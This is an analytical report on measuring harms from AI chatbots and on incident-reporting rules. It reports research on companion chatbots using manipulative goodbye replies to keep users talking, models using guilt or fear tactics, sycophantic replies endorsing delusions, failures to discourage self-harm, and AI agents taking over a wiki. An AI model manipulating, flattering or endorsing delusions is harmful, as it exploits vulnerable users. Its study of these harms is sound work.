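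De Freitas and colleagues tested the effects of such replies by having 1,161 adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave a randomly chosen type of reply, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
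| Hint that the user would miss something | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Physical restraint, described in words | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Suggestion that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claim that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

The researchers describe the increase in engagement as up to 14-fold. In absolute terms, the most effective reply ("But before you go, I want to say one more thing") kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average. They stayed mainly out of curiosity, and enjoyment didn't explain the increase for any type of reply. Some of the other replies provoked angry responses. Of 250 sampled people who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

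A further experiment helps explain why such tactics seldom lead to complaints. The researchers showed each of 1,137 people one of these replies and asked how they would react. Claims of neediness and descriptions of restraint made people more inclined to stop using the app and warn others about it. The tactic that kept people longest, hinting that they would miss something, was among the least likely to produce a complaint. It made people no more inclined to quit or to warn others, although they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

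### From an effect to a harm rate

To estimate a harm rate from these effects, we would need to know how often chatbots behave this way without a researcher's instructions, how long the effects last, and how badly they harm the person.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, measured how often Google's Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one such tactic when the researchers told it to use them. The share was 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because a chatbot doesn't normally have such a hidden goal.

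The frequency of these tactics was also a poor guide to their effect. Both versions of the model changed more minds about policy than slanted information cards did, but the version that used manipulative tactics more than three times as often did no better than the other. That version did do better on some measures in the financial and health tasks. We therefore can't estimate harm by counting manipulative replies and multiplying by a standard amount of harm per reply.

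The companion-app audit comes closer to measuring how often chatbots manipulate people unprompted, because it tested products as the public gets them. Anthropic's study of disempowerment used real conversations with Claude, but it couldn't confirm whether anyone came to harm.

Effects on opinion fade considerably. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. But these participants mostly had just a few short conversations, and nobody knows whether a chatbot's influence fades or accumulates when someone talks to it every day.

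The harm to the person is the hardest part to measure. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, the wrong of bypassing someone's judgment, from *outcome harm*, the damage that follows. If process harm counts, every manipulative reply is a harm, although few would appear in an incident database. A slightly changed opinion about tax policy may not qualify if only outcome harm counts.

One way to measure outcome harm is to tell people what happened and see whether they change their minds. Salvi and colleagues let participants swap their book for $1, and roughly a third kept the book. After the researchers revealed which titles were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had pushed sponsored titles, meaning about one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their minds. The share fell by 1.2 points in the search group. The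 loss was tiny, but the same method could work for a subscription or an investment.

For a rough calculation about companion apps, suppose someone has one conversation a day. De Freitas and colleagues examined three sets of real conversations, and in two of them, about 12% of the conversations included a goodbye.

| Step | Figure | Result for one user in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | One a day (invented) | 365 |
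| User says goodbye | 12% | 44 |
| Reply is manipulative | 37.4% | 16 |
| Extra time per manipulative reply | 26 to 82 seconds | 7 to 22 minutes |

Few people would call losing 22 minutes a year a harm, but that average may not describe the people most at risk, and the experiment cut everyone off after ten extra minutes. Suppose one user in 100 is a lonely teenager or an insomniac who stays another two hours each time. That person would lose about 33 hours a year, perhaps much of it sleep, and an app with a million users would have 10,000 such people.

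A company could look for these harms by having its chatbot give a randomly chosen group of users a plain goodbye, then comparing their late-night use and spending with other users' over several months. It would need to report results for the heaviest users separately, because an average across all users could obscure their losses.

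## Can the harms, and the products, be ranked against each other?

False answers, manipulation, psychosis and suicide enter the public record in different ways, so the harm with the most entries isn't necessarily the most common. Comparisons between chatbots have the same problem.

### From a ratio of counts to a ratio of harms

A recorded count is exposure times harm rate times recording probability. Dividing one count by another gives:

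**recorded A / recorded B = (exposure A / exposure B) × (harm rate A / harm rate B) × (recording probability A / recording probability B)**

The ratio of the counts equals the ratio of the harm rates only if A and B have the same exposure and the same recording probability, or if the differences cancel out. Two harms from the same chatbot in the same year have the same exposure, but their recording probabilities can be very different.

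Suppose the records contain 60 deaths and 1,000 minor harms from false answers, and a chatbot really caused all of them.

| | Deaths | Minor harms from false answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 60 | 1,000 |
| Recording probability | 0.2 | 0.001 |
| Actual harms | 60 / 0.2 = 300 | 1,000 / 0.001 = 1,000,000 |

Minor harms outnumber deaths by 17 to one in the records but, given these probabilities of being recorded, by 3,333 to one in reality. Minor harms are more common even if the probabilities are badly wrong. Deaths could be more common only if a minor harm were more than 17 times as likely as a death to be recorded, and a death is almost certainly more likely to be recorded than a minor harm.

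Other pairs are harder to rank. In the news articles that Chung, Bernier and Hudon coded, 35 described a suicide and 12 a psychiatric hospitalization. If we treat each article as a separate case, hospitalizations would be the more common outcome as long as journalists were more than three times as likely to write about a suicide as about a hospitalization. A gap that large is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

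To compare the total burden of two harms, we also need to decide how bad each one is. The table expresses the million minor harms as an equivalent number of deaths.

| Weight of one minor harm | Burden of a million minor harms | Larger burden |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 of a death | 100 deaths | The 300 deaths |
| 0.0003 of a death | 300 deaths | Neither |
| 0.001 of a death | 1,000 deaths | The minor harms |

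The ranking reverses between a weight of 0.0001 and one of 0.001, and people could reasonably defend either. If a government will spend up to $10 million to prevent one death, these weights correspond to losses of $1,000 and $10,000. A wasted $20 train ticket would have a weight of 0.000002, so a million of them would equal two deaths. Some people reject the calculation because they think no number of wasted tickets can be as bad as a death.

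The weight at which minor harms match the deaths also depends on how likely a minor harm is to be recorded. If only one in 10,000 is recorded, there are ten million minor harms in all, and that weight is 0.00003.

### Scoring severity

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates entries in the AI Incident Database for 13 types of harm, including physical, financial and psychological harm, on a five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. The scale leaves out diffuse harms that build up over many events. "Negligible" also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type, so the rating can mean either that the harm was small or that none was reported.

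Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks of an early version of the project's rating tool that about 20% of incidents might be rated one or two levels away from where a human would rate them. Disagreement was more common for harms that require interpretation than for quantified harms. The project has since improved the tool.

Even perfect ratings would not provide the weights we need, because Mylius does not claim that a level means the same thing for different types of harm. The thresholds in a related scale show how far apart they can be. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used these levels in a survey of 272 AI experts:

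| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Dollars per casualty if the limits were equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | About $1 million (upper limits) |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | $10,000 (upper limits) |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | More than $100 billion | $100,000 (lower limits) |

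Treating the levels as equivalent would mean valuing a life at $1 million in one row and $10,000 in the next. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm. The levels are also too wide for most chatbot cases. One suicide and a disaster with 99 casualties are both "substantial", and user losses of $20 and $500,000 both fall below that level.

Statistical methods can't fix this if they measure something else. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analyzed the MIT ratings of 1,498 incidents using versions of the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms scored highest. But the index measures how concentrated the ratings are, not how much harm occurred, so a type of harm that is absent from almost every incident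 can score high. Only 24 of the incidents fell under socioeconomic and environmental harms.

The data are also a poor basis for ranking chatbot harms in particular. Only 42 incidents (3%) fell under human-computer interaction, the category that includes overreliance and unsafe use. The ten types of harm analyzed did not include psychological harm, so the data might barely reflect a delusion that led to no injury or financial loss.

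Public health researchers measure illness and death in a common unit, the year of healthy life lost. They give each condition a *disability weight* between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death) and multiply it by how long the condition lasts. For a death, they count the years the person would otherwise have lived. The weights and life expectancies in this table are invented.

| Harm | Calculation | Healthy years lost |
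|---|---|---|
| Suicide at 16 | 60 years × 1 | 60 |
| Fatal fall at 76 | 10 years × 1 | 10 |
| Four-month psychotic episode in a healthy person | 4/12 × 0.6 | 0.2 |
| The same episode in someone whose illness already had a weight of 0.4 | 4/12 × (0.6 − 0.4) | 0.07 |
| A week of needless worry | 1/52 × 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Loss of $1,000 | No weight exists | Not counted |

By this measure, a million weeks of worry equal about 16 suicides at age 16. The method works best for a diagnosed illness with a known duration. Many people who reported a harm to the Human Line Project had lost a relationship or a job. Disability weights don't cover those losses or the wrong of being deceived. The fourth row also depends on what would have happened otherwise.

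Insurers measure severity in money, as the average payment per claim. This makes very different harms comparable, but only if they lead to claims. Suppose one family receives $5 million after a suicide. The insurer's records would contain that payment but none of the ten million $20 losses in the earlier example, even though those losses add up to 40 times as much. Payments also depend on who was legally at fault, how much the policy covers and how well the lawyers negotiated.

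### Expert judgment

Experts can rank hazards without calculating a burden. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* announced such a ranking for 2026 by ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit. ECRI ranked misuse of chatbots first, ahead of sudden losses of access to hospital computer systems (second) and tubes connected to the wrong patient line (fifth).

ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) explains how the list is made. Staff nominate topics based on incident investigations, laboratory tests, hospital visits, published research and thousands of problem reports. Other staff and outside advisers then choose ten. ECRI's *Top 10 Health Tech Hazards for 2023* described a vote followed by a committee debate.

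The selectors consider how severe, frequent, widespread and hard to notice a hazard is, whether it is preventable, and how much publicity it is likely to get. Every hazard on the list must be preventable to some degree, but any one of the other criteria can be enough, so a hazard could make the list mainly because it is expected to attract publicity. ECRI states that the topics are not necessarily the most frequently reported problems or the most severe.

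The public evidence on chatbots consists mostly of bad answers, not injured patients. In one of ECRI's tests, a chatbot wrongly approved placing a surgical electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, which could have caused burns. ECRI cites actual deaths from misconnected tubes, which it ranks four places below chatbots. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* adds that ECRI tested only general-purpose chatbots, so the ranking doesn't apply to those designed for health.

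First place may still be reasonable because so many people are exposed. ECRI cites an OpenAI estimate that more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information. If one in a million of them came to harm, that would be 40 people a day, or 14,600 a year. At one in 100 million, the total would be 146 a year. ECRI has not published a rate that would help decide between these figures. In August, seven months after launching the list, ECRI (2026) expanded its reporting network to capture AI errors and called for more data on them.

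Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put false information among the five most severe of 24 AI risks. But they were judging harm from all kinds of AI over the next five years, including outcomes that might kill more than a million people. We therefore can't use their judgments to compare false answers with suicides among chatbot users today.

### Is ChatGPT more dangerous than other chatbots?

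ChatGPT features in many of the best-known cases, but it also has 1.2 billion weekly users, by OpenAI's count. In Chung and colleagues' collection, 11 articles about fatal outcomes among minors concerned ChatGPT and eight concerned Character.AI, so Character.AI had more articles per user. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when the first of these articles appeared. To have the same number of articles per user, Character.AI would have needed about 580 million (800 million × 8/11), far more than it had. Using ChatGPT's current figure raises that to about 870 million.

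By this measure, Character.AI looks much more dangerous, but two further adjustments narrow the gap. If half of Character.AI's users were minors, compared with 5% of ChatGPT's, it would have needed only 58 million users to match ChatGPT's number of articles per minor. If its young users also spent three times as long talking to it, it would have needed only 19 million to match ChatGPT's number of articles per hour of use by minors. We can't say which product had the higher rate without knowing the ages of their users and how long they spent on each. The articles may also describe as few as two deaths, which is too few for any ranking.

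Comparing ChatGPT with similar general-purpose chatbots is no easier. Suppose ChatGPT accounts for 80% of recorded deaths and 60% of use. The table corrects for one difference at a time. All the figures, here and in the table, are invented.

| Correction | ChatGPT's apparent risk compared with its rivals' |
|---|---|
| None (80% of deaths against 20%) | 4 times as high |
| Use (60% against 40%) | 2.7 times as high |
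| ChatGPT users are 1.5 times as likely to be vulnerable | 1.8 times as high |
| A death linked to ChatGPT is twice as likely to make the news | 0.9 times as high |

These corrections move ChatGPT from four times as dangerous as its rivals to slightly safer, although none of them is extreme. Even its share of use is uncertain, because companies may count weekly or monthly users and the same person may use several chatbots. Nobody has published comparable figures on how many of each chatbot's users are vulnerable, or on how much the product involved affects whether a death makes the news.

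### Whose incidents enter the records

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. Removing hazards and merging duplicates left 9,001 incidents. They counted later lawsuits as part of the original incident.

OpenAI did not file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, but of the companies that did, only Alphabet had more incidents. Alphabet's incidents involve other products as well as chatbots, so this comparison doesn't rank chatbots. In one incident its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and in another, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%.

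Many records don't identify a product. Of 3,828 incidents in which people misused AI, 1,706 were recorded without the name of any company that had provided or deployed the system. If journalists are more likely to recognize output from a famous chatbot, its share of the identified cases will be too high. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

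They also examined whether companies' own reports fill the gaps. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports with the regulator before and after the event. In half of these cases, the company had never disclosed that type of risk. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%). Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclosed little about the risks of people relying too heavily on their chatbots or using them unsafely.

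That means the filings can't correct a news-based ranking. The companies didn't necessarily break the law, because these filings only have to cover risks that matter to investors. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies that did not file such reports are missing from the 1,901 incidents, and five companies account for 76% of those incidents.

### Ranking what chatbots say

Researchers can avoid the problem of uneven recording by asking every chatbot the same questions. Cantor, Huang and colleagues did this in March 2026 with 30 questions related to suicide (*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 2026). They asked five models each question 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the programming interface, which other companies use to build a model into their own products.

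They then counted direct answers, those that gave specific information or guidance on the question. Clinicians had rated six of the questions very high risk, so each model gave 600 answers to these questions by each route.

| Model | Direct answers in the app | Direct answers through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 86 (14.3%) | 95 (15.8%) |
| ChatGPT | 35 (5.8%) | 1 (0.2%) |
| Grok | 16 (2.7%) | 258 (43.0%) |
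| Llama | 1 (0.2%) | 100 (16.7%) |
| Claude | 0 | 289 (48.2%) |

Claude gave the fewest direct answers in the app but the most through the programming interface. ChatGPT gave the second most in the app and the fewest through the interface. Cantor and colleagues conclude that safety in an app can depend heavily on protections the company adds around the model. A video game or companion app built on the same model may lack those protections. If someone came to harm through such an app, the ranking would also depend on whether the records named the app or the model behind it.

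The ranking of the apps is also uncertain, because a single question produced 83 of Gemini's 86 direct answers and 25 of ChatGPT's 35. Without that question, ChatGPT would have ten direct answers, Gemini would have three, and the other apps would have none.

A direct answer can be safer than a refusal. Two of the less risky questions asked for advice about suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT's app answered these directly 191 times out of 200, and Grok's app never did. A ranking based on all 30 questions would credit Grok for not directly answering these two, although a person in crisis might have needed the advice. Cantor and colleagues call directness a coarse measure of safety, and they tested only single questions, not long conversations.

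*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested longer exchanges by having each model write the chatbot's next reply to 589 excerpts from the chat logs of delusional spirals described earlier. The models ranked differently depending on the behavior. The smallest Qwen model tested was the least sycophantic, with sycophancy in 9.9% of its replies, compared with about 21% for GPT-5.4. But it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Longer conversations also made some behavior worse. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

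The choice of conversations can exaggerate how much newer models have improved. Moore and colleagues selected excerpts in which the original chatbot, usually GPT-4o, had behaved badly. In those excerpts, 86.2% of the original replies showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate was 50.3%, while GPT-5.4's was 15.6%. GPT-5.4 therefore improved on GPT-4o by about 35 percentage points under the same conditions, though a comparison with the original replies would suggest 71.

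None of these tests ranks the chatbots by harm, because the number of people harmed also depends on who asks and what they do with the answer. Suppose people ask Gemini's app 1,000 very-high-risk questions and ChatGPT's app 5,000. At the rates Cantor and colleagues measured, Gemini would give 143 direct answers and ChatGPT 292, although Gemini is more than twice as likely to answer a given question directly. If more of Gemini's users were in immediate danger, Gemini could still contribute to more deaths than ChatGPT.

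## Which reporting rules would supply the missing numbers?

To turn a count of chatbot harms into a rate, we need to know how many people used the chatbot and what share of the harms were recorded. Companies know the first number and could measure much of the second, but the main incident-reporting rules in California and the EU don't require them to publish either.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Must reports include the amount of use? | Who sees the data | In force in December 2026? |
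|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | A yearly deadline | No | Everyone | Yes, but annual reports start in July 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | A "critical safety incident" | No | The state, which writes a yearly summary | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | A "serious incident" | No | National authorities | Main duties postponed to December 2027 or later |
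| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers | A "serious incident" | No | The European Commission | Yes |
| OECD common reporting framework | Anyone who chooses to | Nothing | No duty to report at all | Depends on who uses it | Voluntary |

### California's count of crisis referrals

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to TechInformed's *California passes SB 243 first child safety rules for AI chatbots*. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. From July 2027, companies must report annually how many of these referrals they made in the previous calendar year, and the state must post the data online.

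The number of referrals will be hard to interpret because the law requires chatbots to make them, so it mostly counts replies that went right. Suppose 20,000 users of each of two apps mention suicide, and one app refers 18,000 of them while the other refers 6,000. The second app would seem to have a much smaller problem in the state's data, although it failed to refer 14,000 people, compared with 2,000 for the first. The law also limits the reports to the items it lists, which don't include the number of users.

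An earlier draft of the law would have produced more useful data. It would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself brought up suicide, according to a California Legislature analysis. A California State Assembly committee analysis also describes regular outside audits. The number of times a chatbot raised the subject would have been much closer to a count of self-harm encouragement, but the final law requires neither that number nor the audits.

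It is also uncertain which products must report. Another California Legislature analysis contrasts ChatGPT and Gemini with apps marketed as companions, such as Replika and Character.AI. But the legal definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on its marketing, so ChatGPT may be covered too. If it isn't, the data will leave out the product involved in many of the best-known cases.

In September 2026 California passed another chatbot law, named after Adam Raine. It requires safety plans, time limits for minors, and alerts to parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Under the law, companies must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). Companies that determine ages will know how many minors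 use their chatbots, which is one of the numbers missing from the comparison between ChatGPT and Character.AI.

They may not have to publish it, though. A California Legislature analysis describes a version of the bill that provided for a public complaint channel, researchers' access to anonymized audit data and a yearly public report from 2028. CalMatters summarizes another version, which made audit reports to the state's attorney general confidential. Audits would mainly show whether companies follow the rules, not how many users come to harm. The bill's title in LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) doesn't list the section on referral counts among its amendments, so those counts apparently still lack a denominator.

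### Rules for disasters and serious incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. These duties began in January 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*.

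The definition covers four kinds of event:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so 60 separate suicides would not qualify. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymized summary is due in 2027.

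The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. Its definition of a serious incident includes any death, serious harm to health or serious harm to property that an AI system directly or indirectly leads to. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report these incidents to national authorities, but ordinary chatbots mostly fall outside the high-risk categories. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU has also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement only gave more time.

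Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. In 2026 OpenAI filed a report after its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) took over a German wiki. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that nobody died and that the event doesn't obviously meet the legal definition of a serious incident. The Commission confirmed the filing but didn't say when it received the report or which article the report fell under. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. So regulators may learn a good deal from this rule, but outsiders still can't count the reports.

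The OECD's common reporting framework is a template for describing incidents consistently. Its definition of an incident, as quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), includes any harm to health or property that an AI system directly or indirectly causes. The definition sets no minimum severity, so it covers far more chatbot harms than the laws do, but nobody has to use the framework.

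To see which harms the reporting rules miss, suppose a man dies by suicide after a general-purpose chatbot discussed methods with him, and a woman loses $5,000 because the same chatbot gave her the wrong tax deadline. The table assumes that each rule applies where they live.

| Rule | The suicide | The false answer |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Nobody reports the death, but any crisis referrals he received may enter the yearly count | Not reported |
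| SB 53 | Not reported: one death, with no catastrophe or loss of control | Not reported |
| EU, high-risk systems | Not reported, because the chatbot isn't a high-risk system | Not reported, for the same reason |
| EU, most powerful models | Reported if the company accepts that the chatbot contributed | Probably not reported, because the loss is too small |
| OECD definition | An incident if the chatbot contributed, but reporting is voluntary | Arguably an incident, but reporting is voluntary |

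Only one of the legal duties, an EU rule, could require a company to report a death like Adam Raine's, and it depends on what caused the death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death, so a company in its position could argue that it had nothing to report. A severe psychotic episode might qualify under the same rule. If a companion app manipulated a teenager into staying up every night, probably none of these laws would require a report.

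### What aviation and medicine teach

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting systems in nine American industries. It finds that few of these systems help people both learn from incidents and punish those responsible, because people who expect a fine are reluctant to report.

Aviation's best-known voluntary reporting system avoids this problem by keeping reports away from the regulator. Since 1975, pilots and other staff have sent more than two million reports to the space agency NASA, which runs the system and removes their names. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use the reports to penalize anyone. But when the rail industry copied the system, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI may be more like rail, since developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

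Medicine relies more on legal duties. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database come from manufacturers that are legally required to file them. Mandatory rules work best when they are precise. When American car safety rules were vague about which documents companies had to hand over, manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety.

Neither approach produces a rate unless somebody also measures how many incidents go unreported. In aviation, an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the regulator's systems, so analysts can divide the count by 0.91, which adds about a tenth. For drug side effects, the median reporting rate is 6%, so they would have to multiply the count by about 17.

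Who reports also affects how much is missing. In a European survey, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. If chatbot users behave similarly, a government hotline would miss most complaints unless companies had to pass theirs on. Reports from families, doctors and coroners could add cases that companies never hear about. In one emergency department, patients and relatives helped identify incidents even though staff reported most of them.

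Anonymity encourages people to report incidents but makes the reports harder to investigate. It would also make duplicates harder to find, since two anonymous reports of one suicide might be counted as two deaths. A confidential system, in which only the agency knows who filed each report, would reduce this problem.

Who investigates also matters. The US National Transportation Safety Board examines transport accidents but has no power to regulate, which makes companies more willing to cooperate. A similar body for chatbots could examine the logs in a disputed death without having to decide whether to fine anyone, and it could recommend changes even where it couldn't determine the cause.

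### What companies would have to keep

Investigators can do little without logs, and the doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning had none to work from. Ezell and colleagues write about AI agents, but much of their advice applies to chatbots. They want developers to keep the user's messages, the system's replies, the hidden instructions the developer gave the model, and the time of each exchange. An incident report should include the exact model version and any settings that affect its replies, so that investigators can try to reproduce them.

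Version records would also make rates more useful. If a company updates its chatbot halfway through a year, a yearly rate mixes the two versions and can hide a dangerous one. Developers should therefore log what changed in each update. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o so flattering, the cause wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which suggested that several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem together.

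Reporting rules can fail if companies delete conversations too soon. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Among people who reported harm to the Human Line Project, symptoms lasted a median of four months. Under a 30-day limit, the conversations in which a delusion began could be deleted before anyone asked for them. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when an investigation needs them or the risk is higher.

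### Demands from the Federal Trade Commission

A regulator can also demand data from particular companies. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The seven included OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI. In October 2026 CBS News reported that the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over safety incidents.

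These demands can produce internal figures that the reporting laws don't cover, such as the number of young users and safety test results. But the answers go to the FTC, and none of the estimates discussed so far uses them. The FTC can publish combined findings from this kind of order, though it may take years. It sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and didn't publish its report until September 2024. A subpoena is part of an investigation into possible lawbreaking, so the public may see the evidence only if the case reaches court.

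### Objections to mandatory reporting

Conversations about suicide are among the most private records a company holds, so users may object to any rule that requires someone to examine them. Publishing a rate requires only totals, and SB 243 already bars companies from including personal information in their reports. For individual cases, Ezell and colleagues suggest including redacted logs in the report and giving investigators fuller ones on request. But someone still has to read some conversations to check the software that counts them. That may lead people to confide less in chatbots, a drawback that reviewing small samples without names would reduce but not eliminate.

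Regulators could also receive more reports than they can read. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, about 1.8 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. One report per person per week would mean 94 million reports a year. A better rule would require individual reports only for deaths and serious injuries, and totals for everything else.

The most difficult objection is that companies may be worse off if they look for incidents, since finding more cases could bring bad publicity and help people who sue them. Wei and Heim note that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. To reassure companies, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models states that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Legal protection for reports could also help. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely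 to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports. For chatbots, however, broad protection could keep evidence from bereaved families.

Requiring every company to measure the same things in the same way would be safer, because no company would gain by not measuring. That will be difficult if each state writes its own rules. If states define a referral or a bad reply differently, nobody will be able to add up the results. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in American states this year. Cybersecurity reporting is already fragmented, with at least 45 requirements across 22 federal agencies.

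### The smallest useful set of figures

Four figures would be enough to estimate how many users receive a certain kind of bad reply. The table gives invented values, covering three months, for replies that encouraged self-harm. Ideally, companies would publish the figures separately for each model version and age group.

| Figure | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Different people who used the chatbot | 10 million |
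| People whose conversations the software flagged | 8,000 |
| Share of a random sample of flagged people whose cases reviewers confirmed | 60% |
| Share of a random sample of all other users in whose conversations reviewers found a missed case | 0.02% |

The software correctly flagged about 4,800 people (60% of 8,000) and missed about 2,000 (0.02% of the other 9,992,000), for a total of about 6,800, or 680 per million users. If the 0.02% came from 20 cases among 100,000 people, the number of missed cases could be between about 1,200 and 3,100 because of chance alone. The total would then be between about 6,000 and 7,900, which is still far more precise than any estimate from incident records. A company could reduce the reading required by sampling more heavily from conversations that mention self-harm.

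None of the laws described here requires companies to publish any of these four figures. California's referral count comes closest, but it may include the same person many times and counts a different kind of reply.

To estimate harm from the number of bad replies, researchers need a fifth figure, which is how much more often people come to harm after a bad reply than similar people do after a good one. Suppose 3% of people attempt suicide within a month of a bad reply, compared with 2% of equally suicidal people who got a good one. Bad replies would then account for about 68 attempts (1% of 6,800), or 6.8 per million users. Companies can't measure this difference in harm alone. That would take a study linking chat logs to health records, with a comparison group that was in fact equally suicidal.
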